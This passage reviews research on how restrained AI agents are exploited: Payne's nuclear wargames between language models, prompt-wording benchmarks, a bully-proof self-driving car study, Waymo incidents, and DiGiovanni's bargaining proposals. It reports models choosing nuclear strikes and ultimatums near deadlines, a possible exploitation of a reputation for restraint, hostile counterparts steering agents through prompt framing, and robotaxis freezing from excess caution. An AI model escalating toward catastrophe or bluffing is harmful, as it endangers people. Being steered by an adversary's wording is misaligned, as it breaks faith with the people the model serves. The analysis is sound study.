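In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mining rights that would all go to the side with more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then issued a strategic nuclear threat, which is an ultimatum. Claude never agreed to the demand, but GPT-5.2 won outright because the rules gave it territory for choosing the higher option.

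A model can make this switch without changing its goals. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −3. If escalating gives a 60 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, it is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 on average. An agent that is behind should wait as long as it thinks waiting gives it more than a 30 percent chance of recovering. On the last turn that chance is zero, so the same agent should escalate. This is dangerous for its opponents because they see only the waiting until it is too late.

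### Three turns of the Regime Survival game

Payne describes a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini in a scenario called Regime Survival. Both sides read in their prompts that the opponent wanted to overthrow their government, that they had 20 turns, and that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. The last statement comes close to suggesting a nuclear strike. The table shows what GPT-5.2 did on the last three turns.

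| Turn | GPT-5.2's public signal | GPT-5.2's choice | What the simulation carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000 |

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini had noticed gaps like this between GPT-5.2's words and actions, and before turn 19 it predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold and mobilise its conventional forces.

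GPT-5.2 was losing, and it reasoned that its move on turn 19 had to prepare for turn 20. It chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised this choice by three rungs, the maximum, to strategic nuclear war (1000). That ended the game with GPT-5.2 as the winner. If jumps of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, this jump had at most a 5 percent chance of happening.

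GPT-5.2 reached 1000 in one other game, where it chose a final nuclear warning (950) and an accident raised it to 1000. Some of the paper's footnotes list 1000 as the model's choice, but the main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 never chose it. Gemini chose 1000 once.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 took advantage of its reputation for not following through, though he leaves open whether it meant to. The signals offer little evidence of planned deception. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced exactly what it then chose to do, and Gemini was caught off guard because it had to move before it could see the announcement.

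The accidents also inflate the summary figures. Payne's results imply that GPT-5.2's highest actions in its eight deadline games were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1000 and 1000, which gives the median of 900. If the model went no higher earlier in the two games with accidents, replacing the accidental 1000s with its own choices lowers the median to about 790, still far above 175. GPT-5.2 won both of those games, and excluding them, its record would be four wins out of six.

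The accident on turn 19 also makes it impossible to say whether GPT-5.2 would have gone back to restraint if Gemini had stopped pushing, as conditional resistance requires. The attack came too late to deter anything. Gemini had kept pushing because it expected GPT-5.2 to hold back, so an agent like this invites pressure through its early restraint and then escalates anyway.

### Concessions that no model chose

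No model chose any of the eight concessions in any of the 21 games. The mildest option any of them used was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne finds this alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

GPT-5.2 was therefore exploited without formally conceding anything. Turn after turn, it chose lower options than its opponents and lost territory under the rules. A test that counted only explicit concessions would not have detected this.

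The missing concessions may reflect the design of the game more than any inability to give way. A player who concedes loses territory and gains nothing in return, and several of the prompts include warnings that backing down will make allies defect or encourage other challengers. Language models concede readily in price bargaining, where a concession can secure a deal.

Panda and Reddie (2026), specialists in wargaming and nuclear policy, offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They point out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war, so models have had little to learn from. They also note that governments tend to exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

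### Was it the deadline?

GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against other models and won six, all of them with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference and the wins had fallen at random, there would be about a 3 percent chance that none fell in the four open-ended games. With so few games, even one recording error would matter. One footnote lists Claude as the winner of a deadline game against GPT-5.2, while the tables list GPT-5.2 as the winner of all three of their deadline games. If the footnote is right, the chance rises to about 7 percent. The escalation figures are more convincing, because GPT-5.2 never went above 450 in an open-ended game and reached at least 450 in every deadline game.

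The larger problem, which Payne acknowledges, is that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. In the games with deadlines, the models were also told that the loser would get nothing, or that defeat would destroy their government. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, the side that was slightly behind reached turn 40, a limit it knew about, without escalating, so a known final turn may not be enough to break its restraint. In earlier rounds, mentioned in an appendix, the deadline was not enforced, and GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when told that survival depended on striking first. That suggests frightening stakes may not be enough either, though Payne gives no scores for those rounds. Playing the same scenario many times with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes.

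GPT-5.2 also never faced a patient opponent under a deadline, because its only game against itself was open-ended. The deadline might have led it to abandon restraint against any opponent, or only against one that had been pushing it for a dozen turns.

The source of the restraint is also uncertain. Payne conjectures that it came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer peaceful answers, a model might learn to avoid escalation even when escalating would help it win. Payne says that nobody outside OpenAI can establish this. Anthropic and Google also train their models on human feedback, so the method alone wouldn't explain why only GPT-5.2 held back. Whatever its source, the restraint was a general caution, and nobody had trained GPT-5.2 to avoid premature commitments or given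 it accommodating partners for that purpose.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the simulation's accident rule, under which accidents can only make an action more aggressive. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and the paper's charts count the results as the models' own actions. The post also objects that the game rewards aggression. These are strong objections to the study's figures on all-out nuclear war, because two thirds of it was accidental. They weaken the finding about GPT-5.2 less, because it chose 725 and 950 itself.

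Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tournament with newer models, although Payne writes that some follow-up work is under way. The closest substitute is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 151 written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Payne's pairs of models could play each scenario only once or twice, so some of his results might have been different if he had repeated the games.

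Jensen and colleagues also kept the scenario the same but added two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. Alarming language alone can therefore weaken restraint in some models. The researchers did not test deadlines.

The language of the prompt may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, the same paper found that some models were far less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese.

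### An earlier model that cooperated to the end

GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, reacted to a short future in the opposite way. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered it and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. They used the same payoffs as Press and Dyson.

Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models were told this. Each tournament began with two copies of every player and ran for five phases. After each phase, players that had scored above average tended to gain copies and the rest tended to lose them.

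| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini cooperated | Final copies of GPT-4o mini | Final copies of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% | 0 | 16 |

A short calculation shows why the last row is so different. If a match has probability p of ending after each round, it lasts 1/p rounds on average. Against an opponent who cooperates until you defect and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, or 3/p per match on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 4 + 1/p on average. Cooperating is better only if p is below 50 percent. When p is 75 percent, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns 5.33.

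Gemini defected almost every time, which was the better choice by this calculation. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before, and no copies of it were left by the third phase. When a match continued after an opponent had exploited it, GPT-4o mini cooperated in the next round only about 17 percent of the time, but most matches ended before it could retaliate.

Payne sees striking parallels between the strategic styles in this study and those in his nuclear games. But OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated more when a match was likely to end soon, while its GPT-5.2 became more aggressive as a deadline approached. The settings differ, since a match that might end at any moment has no known last turn, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. GPT-4o mini is also much older. Still, a developer could not have predicted one model's behavior near the end from the other's.

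### Pressure over Greenland

Some larger experiments also suggest that prompt wording affects how models respond to coercion. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. When it stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell back to near its usual level.

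The models rarely settled the dispute by conceding. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of error-free games, and three of the eight models produced all of those outcomes. Presenting a takeover as a real possibility halved the chance of a peaceful settlement.

These results rest on far more games than Payne's, and they come from changing the wording within a single dispute. But the same models played both the United States and the countries it was pressuring, so a general rise in escalation doesn't show whether the weaker side was resisting or the stronger side was pushing harder. Sensitivity to wording is a risk for a restrained agent because a hostile counterpart writes part of what the agent reads. The counterpart could announce a deadline or describe the stakes as a matter of survival, and so provoke an escalation that its moves alone would not have caused.

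## A cautious self-driving car and the people who bullied it

In Payne's simulation, other language models exploited GPT-5.2's restraint by escalating past it. People can also exploit a restrained machine. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, paired people in an online driving game with a self-driving car that always backed off to avoid a collision. Once people realised this, they tended to take the car's turn at every opportunity. A second car followed the same rules but punished drivers in the round after they bullied it, and many of them then stopped bullying it.

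### The one-lane bridge

Two cars approach a bridge from opposite ends, and only one can cross at a time. A person controls one car with the arrow keys and can move forward, wait or back up. A program controls the other car. One car starts noticeably closer to the bridge, which gives it the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them.

A round paid $0.13, minus $0.01 for every two seconds the person took to reach the other side. Someone who crossed in 6 seconds earned $0.10, and someone still waiting when the round ended at 26 seconds earned nothing.

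When the cautious car started further away, it let the person cross first. When it started closer, it set off across the bridge but reversed if the person drove on from the other end. Cooper and colleagues counted it as bullying if the person forced the car off the bridge and finished first when the car had the right of way, or blocked it until time ran out. Driving on carried no risk, because the car always gave way.

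The second car behaved the same way until someone bullied it. It then switched to a punishing mode for the next round and went back to cooperating once the person respected the right of way. This conditional resistance was written as a rule, whereas the Advantage Alignment agents learned from reward to punish and forgive.

### Choosing how hard to punish

The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that players can sustain a fair arrangement by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. But the punishment could be needlessly harsh or dangerous, such as deliberately crashing into the other car. Even without a crash, the self-driving car could block the bridge for the whole round, leaving both sides with nothing.

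Cooper and colleagues wanted a punishment that was just severe enough and cost the car as little as possible. They started from the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses the policy that earns it the most, assuming that the follower will play a best response. They then added a cap on the follower's payoff:

maximise V_car(π, M(π)), subject to V_driver(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

Here π is the car's policy, M(π) is the driver's best response to it, each V is an expected payoff, and θ is the cap. The result is a Stackelberg punishment.

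Without a cap, the car's best policy is to cross first every time, whoever has the right of way, which would make the car the bully. A driver who has to go second can still earn about $0.10, so enforcing a lower cap requires the car to waste some of the driver's time as well. This also delays the car, so it holds the driver up only as long as the cap requires. It can do this by driving slowly, without threatening a crash.

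The researchers set the cap at $0.02. In punishing mode, the car blocks the bridge for 18 seconds before moving on. A driver who gets across 4 seconds later has taken 22 seconds and earns exactly $0.02.

The researchers calculated the policy using a simplified game in which crossing first is worth about 12 cents to the driver. Bullying therefore gains a driver about 2 cents and costs 8 to 10 cents in the next round. Punishing is also expensive for the car, which could earn at most 4 cents after sitting on the bridge for 18 seconds. If letting a bully through costs the car about 2 cents, each punishment has to prevent roughly three or four later acts of bullying to recover its cost. The car would only lose money by punishing a driver who would barge through regardless.

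### What the drivers did

About 15 percent of the participants never bullied the car. The researchers left them out of the main comparison because someone who never bullied the second car never saw it punish anyone.

| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied once and then stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |
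| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

(The two percentages for the cautious car don't match any whole number of people out of 16 or 18, so the survey may have covered a slightly different group.)

If punishment made no difference, the chance of a gap this large in repeat bullying would be about 0.2 percent. A single punishment did not stop 17 of the 31 bullies, but most drivers stopped after a few rounds. One participant wrote that the car's readiness to give way "made me more aggressive" at first, until a slow round wiped out the gain.

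Most people who faced the cautious car knew they were being unfair. One called the car "completely submissive" and said they had simply done what was best for themselves. An agent that relies on its counterpart's sense of fairness would have done badly with these drivers. Most people did not find the punishing car unreasonable, and its fairness rating was not significantly lower than the cautious car's.

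### A fixed rule, a horn and 20 rounds

The main limit for the transfer question is that engineers programmed the first car's caution, so the car did not learn it with training partners. The car always backed off when a person took the bridge and could not learn to do otherwise. The experiment shows how people treat an agent whose restraint is predictable, but not whether restraint learned with accommodating partners would change under the same treatment.

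The second car also had a horn, which it sounded while a driver was bullying it and throughout each punishing round. Cooper and colleagues observed informally that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. The drivers mostly commented on the lost time, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the delay and the honking. That would take two more groups, one with only the horn and one with only the delay. An AI agent that resists a demand may likewise need to explain why, or its counterpart may see the resistance as aggression.

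The punishment also depends on meeting the same driver again, as the car always did in the game. On a public road, the next driver is usually a stranger, and a car that blocks a bridge delays everyone queuing behind it. The calculation would also be hard to extend to traffic, because there is probably no efficient way to do it once both cars can move at the same time or chance affects the outcome.

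### Bullying on real roads

A robotaxi company may meet the same driver many times without knowing it, but the driver can learn from one car how the rest of the fleet is likely to behave. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver explains that she goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop." She reasoned the same way as the people who bullied the cautious car, although she was risking a real collision to save a few seconds.

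Some people have used the cars' caution to trap passengers. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who attacked an occupied Waymo for about six minutes. The company told the passengers it would not manually direct the car away while someone stood nearby. The car drove off only after bystanders distracted the man and he moved away. In an earlier case reported by KQED, two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the passenger's phone number. A car that threatened to run people over would be far worse, so in these cases the operator has good reason to accept some exploitation and rely on other protection, such as the police.

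Legal penalties could in theory deter people from obstructing the cars. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* considers such a scheme but concludes that no Western city would take the political risk. It adds that the operators avoid punitive measures.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested an approach that doesn't require a vehicle to remember anyone. They wanted to avoid the "freezing robot problem", in which pedestrians learn that a vehicle always yields and step out so often that it makes no progress. Their vehicle chooses between full and half speed every half second. It becomes more likely to slow down as a pedestrian gets closer, but until one side gives way, there is always some chance it won't. This is a form of partial refusal, which can work even in a one-off encounter.

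In the experiment, 27 people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the walkers had to take very small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment. The walkers usually gave way before they got dangerously close, and when the two were on course to meet, the vehicle went first 43 percent of the time. But the walkers behaved as if a clash were only as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the walkers may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close pass more than a collision, or trusting the passenger to intervene.

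The passenger made three emergency stops. The walkers involved all said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without one. Their behaviour shows how hard it is to make such a threat credible when people know someone will step in. Soni and Fox also had no comparison group with a vehicle that always yielded, so they can't tell how much bullying the threat prevented.

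### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

Waymo has made its cars more assertive but, as far as its public statements show, has not added anything like Cooper and colleagues' punishment. In June 2025, SFist (2025) described cars that began rolling forward at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had completely cleared the road. That December, the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, who said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

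The change at stop signs is close to the bridge game. Waymos used to let the other driver go if both arrived together. Bindley said in a WUKY radio interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), that a Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn. Such a car keeps its right of way, which is milder than punishing anyone. It also treats every driver alike, so it doesn't need to recognise a previous bully.

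The company had another reason to reduce its cars' caution. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many cars requested them at once that a backlog formed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that some froze and caused traffic jams. The company then updated the software so that cars would act more decisively in an outage. Although nobody was bullying the cars that night, a check that was sensible for one car became harmful when many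 stopped to make it at the same time. A test with a few patient partners could easily miss this drawback of restraint.

### What followed

According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, Waymo's director of product management, David Margines, had expected a trade-off but found none. He argues that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what other drivers expect. The company's crash figures are consistent with this. In May 2025, Waymo (2025) reported 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human drivers, and by December it gave Bindley a figure of 91 percent. But the December figure appears to cover all the company's driverless miles, including those from the cautious years, so any harm from the change would be slow to show up in it.

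Some later reports were less reassuring. In September 2025, police near San Francisco stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. By early December, a school district in Austin knew of 20 times that school year that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). The company agreed to a software recall that week (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). None of these reports links the school bus incidents to the assertiveness changes, and the incidents may have had a separate cause.

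An encounter in November 2026 reversed the roles in the bridge game. California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway while they cleared debris. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a driverless Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to the line. California banned the company's robotaxis from its freeways after several incidents, including this one. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic.

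Again, nobody has shown that the earlier changes caused this. But an agent that has learned to stand up to people who block its way also needs to recognise those who are entitled to block it. The police officers and the man who trapped the passengers in San Francisco all blocked the car, but only the officers had the authority to do so.

Robotaxis also increasingly have to deal with one another. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of a standoff between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon-owned Zoox. Herger points out that developers trained these cars to cope with human drivers, while other robotaxis are unpredictable in a different way. If each company makes its cars more assertive because human drivers usually give way, the cars could handle people well and still get stuck when they meet each other.

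## Two proposals for answering a committed opponent

The punishing car on the one-lane bridge could deter a bully because it met the same driver again in the next round. An ultimatum may come only once, from an opponent already committed to its demand, so the agent can deter it only through how it replies the first time. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have proposed two approaches. One is to refuse unfair demands just often enough that the opponent gains nothing by making them. The other is for both sides to keep their demands but agree on a less destructive way to settle a clash.

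### Refusing just often enough

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses the name "Fair Policy" for the common suggestion to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, among those who rely on it.

Suppose a counterpart proposes how to divide 100 units. The agent can only accept or refuse, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The agent thinks 50 each is fair, but the counterpart offers it 30. Accepting is the best response, since 30 is better than nothing. But a counterpart that knows the agent will accept has an incentive to make this offer, or a worse one.

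If the agent accepts with probability p, the counterpart earns 70p on average, which is less than the 50 it would get from a fair offer whenever p is below 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the agent accepts 70 percent of the time, the counterpart averages 49 and the agent averages 21. More generally, if the counterpart tries to keep d units and the agent thinks the counterpart's fair share is f, the agent should accept with a probability slightly below f/d.

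| Offer to the agent | Counterpart keeps | Agent accepts slightly less than | Agent's average, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 83% of the time | 33.3 |
| 30 | 70 | 71% | 21.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 63% | 12.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 56% | 5.6 |

Even an offer of 10 succeeds more than half the time. An agent that refused every unfair offer would also deter a counterpart that knew its policy, but it would earn nothing from counterparts that made such offers anyway.

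The same reasoning gives the rate of 1 in 101 for Chicken with a crash at −100. In any version of the game, the agent removes a committed driver's gain by going straight more often than

(bully's payoff if the agent yields − fair payoff) / (bully's payoff if the agent yields − crash payoff)

Here the fair payoff is what each driver gets if both swerve. The rate varies widely between the versions of Chicken in the earlier experiments.

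| Version of Chicken | Agent must go straight more than | Agent's average if it always yields | Agent's average at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at −100 | 1 time in 101 | −1 | −1.98 |
| Hutter's payoffs | 1 time in 7 | 0 | −4.3 |
| Melting Pot's payoffs | 2 times in 5 | 2 | 1.2 |

The agent has to risk a crash more often when the crash is milder. If it resisted 2 times in 5 with a crash at −100, it would lose 40.6 points on average, so it has to learn to calculate how often to resist instead of learning a fixed rate.

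### A counterpart that commits without looking

The Fair Policy deters only counterparts that take it into account before they commit, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason to assume they will. The agent refuses to base its policy on the counterpart's demand because it doesn't want to be exploited, and a counterpart can reason the same way. If it expects many agents to give in to a fixed demand, it may commit to demanding 70 without finding out whom it faces. The agent's refusals then leave both sides worse off without deterring anyone.

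Such a counterpart may be choosing reasonably. DiGiovanni distinguishes between a strategy that turns out well and one that is a good bet given what the agent knew when it chose. Suppose a share s of agents accept an offer of 30 only 70 percent of the time, and the rest always accept. A counterpart that can't tell them apart earns an average of 70 − 21s by keeping 70, which is more than 50 unless s is above 95 percent. Refusing just often enough deters a counterpart that knows the agent's policy, but it has little effect on one that chooses based on the whole population.

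Harsher refusals would deter more of these counterparts. If the resisting agents always refused, they would need to be only 29 percent of the population to make the demand unprofitable. But they would get nothing from any counterpart that committed anyway.

The problem would disappear if all capable agents adopted the Fair Policy. Yudkowsky expects something like this partly because he suspects that if highly capable agents can find a way to cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they can also find a way out of ultimatums. DiGiovanni replies that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can agree to aim for mutual cooperation, and each can promise to cooperate if the other makes the same promise, whereas players in Chicken and the ultimatum game disagree about which outcome to aim for.

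He also doubts that greater intelligence would lead agents to bargain the same way. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and AIs that have dealt with different counterparts in minor negotiations may learn different lessons. This applies to restraint, because two very capable agents could still disagree about how an ultimatum is likely to turn out if one practised with accommodating partners and the other with pushovers.

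Another proposal is for an agent to be "updateless", which means acting as a wiser version of its past self would have wanted, without letting new information weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments. But if two such agents both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's move.

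He objects to being confident that the Fair Policy is a complete solution. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and he thinks aggressive demands will be uncommon because more agents will accept fair ones.

### Two honest agents with different ideas of fairness

The Fair Policy can also go wrong when nobody is trying to exploit anyone, if the agents disagree about what is fair. DiGiovanni set this problem aside in his 2023 post by assuming that agents who want a fair deal agree on what it is. In his 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, he warns that even advanced AIs might not agree.

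Suppose each of two agents sincerely believes that it deserves 60 of the 100 units. One of them, chosen at random, makes the offer and asks for 60. The other thinks the first deserves only 40, so it accepts slightly less than 40/60, or two thirds, of the time. Each agent therefore averages at most 33.3 units, and they lose the whole 100 at least a third of the time. If each believed it deserved 80, they would reach a deal less than a quarter of the time and average at most 12.5 units each. This is still better than refusing every time, but they lose most of the units even though neither has done anything it would regard as aggressive.

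DiGiovanni quotes an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky for this situation. An agent starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 points for each side. If the other side refuses, the agent offers a series of outcomes that are worse for both, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. The other side makes similar offers based on its own idea of fairness, and the two should meet somewhere in between unless one has a very skewed view. Neither gains by exaggerating what it thinks is fair, because every step away from the agent's fair outcome leaves the other side with less.

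DiGiovanni agrees that this works if both sides take part, but describes a case in which one might refuse. An AI called Clippy is confident that its counterpart, Friendly, will back down in an ordinary confrontation. Clippy worries that if it joins the procedure, Friendly will no longer fear a disastrous fight and will demand more, so it stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy joins, but to check that promise, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which no record of Friendly's actual behaviour can show.

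### Replies to the objections

One reply is that a counterpart that commits too early has made a mistake. DiGiovanni quotes a post by Udell, who argues that a bot could beat Yudkowsky in a commitment race only by altering itself before it understood why this was useful, and so would win "by accident". That may describe the bot's reasoning fairly, but it doesn't help the agent facing the bot. As the 95 percent figure shows, a counterpart might also commit after a sensible calculation.

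In the comments, a reader called interstice suggests that agents may have other reasons to keep their demands modest. An agent might read its counterpart's code and see that the counterpart won't accept an unfair deal, or learn from experience that most agents insist on something close to an even split. DiGiovanni answers that the same argument works for an agent committed to a high demand, because others will read its code, see that it won't lower its demand, and lower theirs instead. Insisting on fairness with everyone is also risky if some agents may already have committed to high demands.

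This exchange doesn't settle which side will adapt to the other. An aggressive commitment is a poor strategy if code is easy to read and most agents are fair, but a good one if most agents yield. The Fair Policy therefore works best in a population where bullying already fails, and agents trained to accommodate one another would not form one.

Interstice also asks why humans shouldn't leave these problems to future AIs, which should be better at solving them. DiGiovanni thinks humans can leave some of the problems to them. But he thinks commitment races could be unfamiliar even to an AI that is very capable in other areas, and that its developers might lock in a bad policy before it has had time to think. For example, he would advise against deciding to "just train the Fair Policy with no other robustness measures".

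### What an agent would need to meet to learn the Fair Policy

Accommodating partners never offer the agent 30 units out of 100, so training with them can't teach it how to answer such an offer. Adding bullies that never change their demands would teach it to yield, as Melting Pot's constant hawks do, because yielding earns more. Against a counterpart that always keeps 70, the agent earns 30 if it accepts every time and an average of 21 if it accepts 70 percent of the time.

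An agent can learn partial refusal from reward only if some counterparts take its policy into account when choosing their demands. Suppose each counterpart demands either 50 or 70. A share g of them look at the agent's policy and choose the demand that earns them more, while the rest are locked into 70. Always accepting earns the agent 30 from everyone. The Fair Policy earns it 50 from those that look and about 21 from the rest, which beats always accepting on average if g is above roughly 30 percent. Refusing every unfair offer beats always accepting only if g is above 60 percent. Partial refusal is therefore worth learning with many more locked-in opponents than full refusal is, but not when every opponent is locked in.

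The learning method also matters. In Hutter's ultimatum game, where the Fair Policy would use the five-eighths threshold, LOLA responders sometimes learned to refuse the unfair offer more often, while naive responders learned to accept it.

Counterparts also need a way to know the agent's policy. In a game of Chicken where a crash has a payoff of −100, an agent that goes straight 1 time in 101 has a 37 percent chance of yielding in all of its first 100 encounters. A counterpart that judged the agent by such a record would probably conclude that it always yields, and would commit to going straight. Training partners would need to read the policy directly or watch a very large number of games. Some of them would also have to stay committed whatever the policy was, or the agent would never learn how much it can lose by refusing to yield.

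### Keeping the demands and making conflict cheaper

The second proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in bargaining that benefits every side and doesn't depend on what a fair demand would be. According to DiGiovanni, the rough idea is to make conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

One version uses a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Oesterheld later developed the more general theory of safe Pareto improvements.

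Suppose a counterpart demands 70 units and threatens to destroy the agent's factory, which would cost the counterpart 10. The counterpart expects the agent to give in 80 percent of the time, so the threat is worth 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 10 = 54 units to it on average. The agent then builds a successor that also hates a useless tower, which the counterpart could build for 9. If the successor is just as likely to give in to a threat to build the tower, that threat is worth 54.2, so the counterpart makes that threat instead. When the successor refuses, the counterpart wastes 9 units on a tower and the factory survives.

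With a surrogate goal, the agent still gives in 80 percent of the time and hands over 70 units when it does. The surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that fail and leaves the counterpart slightly better off, so both sides can prefer it. If the counterpart isn't sure that the successor cares about the tower, the agent can compensate for that risk by further reducing what the counterpart loses when it uses the new threat.

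Another version is simulated conflict. Both sides bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. This is a form of renegotiation, in which each side adds a clause to its strategy that takes effect only if bargaining fails and the other side has a similar clause. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over a successor's values. One demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent, with a doomsday device in case of refusal. With the added clauses, they make the same incompatible demands, but each then tries to take over without using the device. The outcome is still not peaceful, but it is better for both than the original one.

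### Why the demands have to stay the same

Making conflict less destructive could encourage agents to demand more. Suppose an agent can demand 50 units, which its counterpart will certainly accept, or 60, which the counterpart will accept 80 percent of the time. If a refusal leads to a war that leaves both with nothing, demanding 60 yields 48 on average, so the agent demands 50. If a refusal instead leads to a simulated war worth an average of 40 to each side, demanding 60 yields 48 + 8 = 56. The agent then demands 60, and a fifth of negotiations end in conflict, up from none.

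The kind of safe Pareto improvement DiGiovanni favours rules this out by holding the agent to its original demand. Raising the demand would make conflict more likely, and lowering it would make the agent easier to exploit. Keeping it the same is meant to ensure that adopting the improvement can't leave either side in a worse bargaining position.

However, a safe Pareto improvement also preserves any weakness in the original strategy. An agent that has learned from accommodating partners to yield to anyone who pressures it will still yield.

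### When each side would join

An agent may choose not to take part in a safe Pareto improvement even if it would make everyone better off. DiGiovanni lists several worries. The other side might join and then demand more. It might stay out and demand more because it knows the agent has joined. Or both might want to join but insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a later post on similar obstacles, including the worry that agents will signal aggressiveness.

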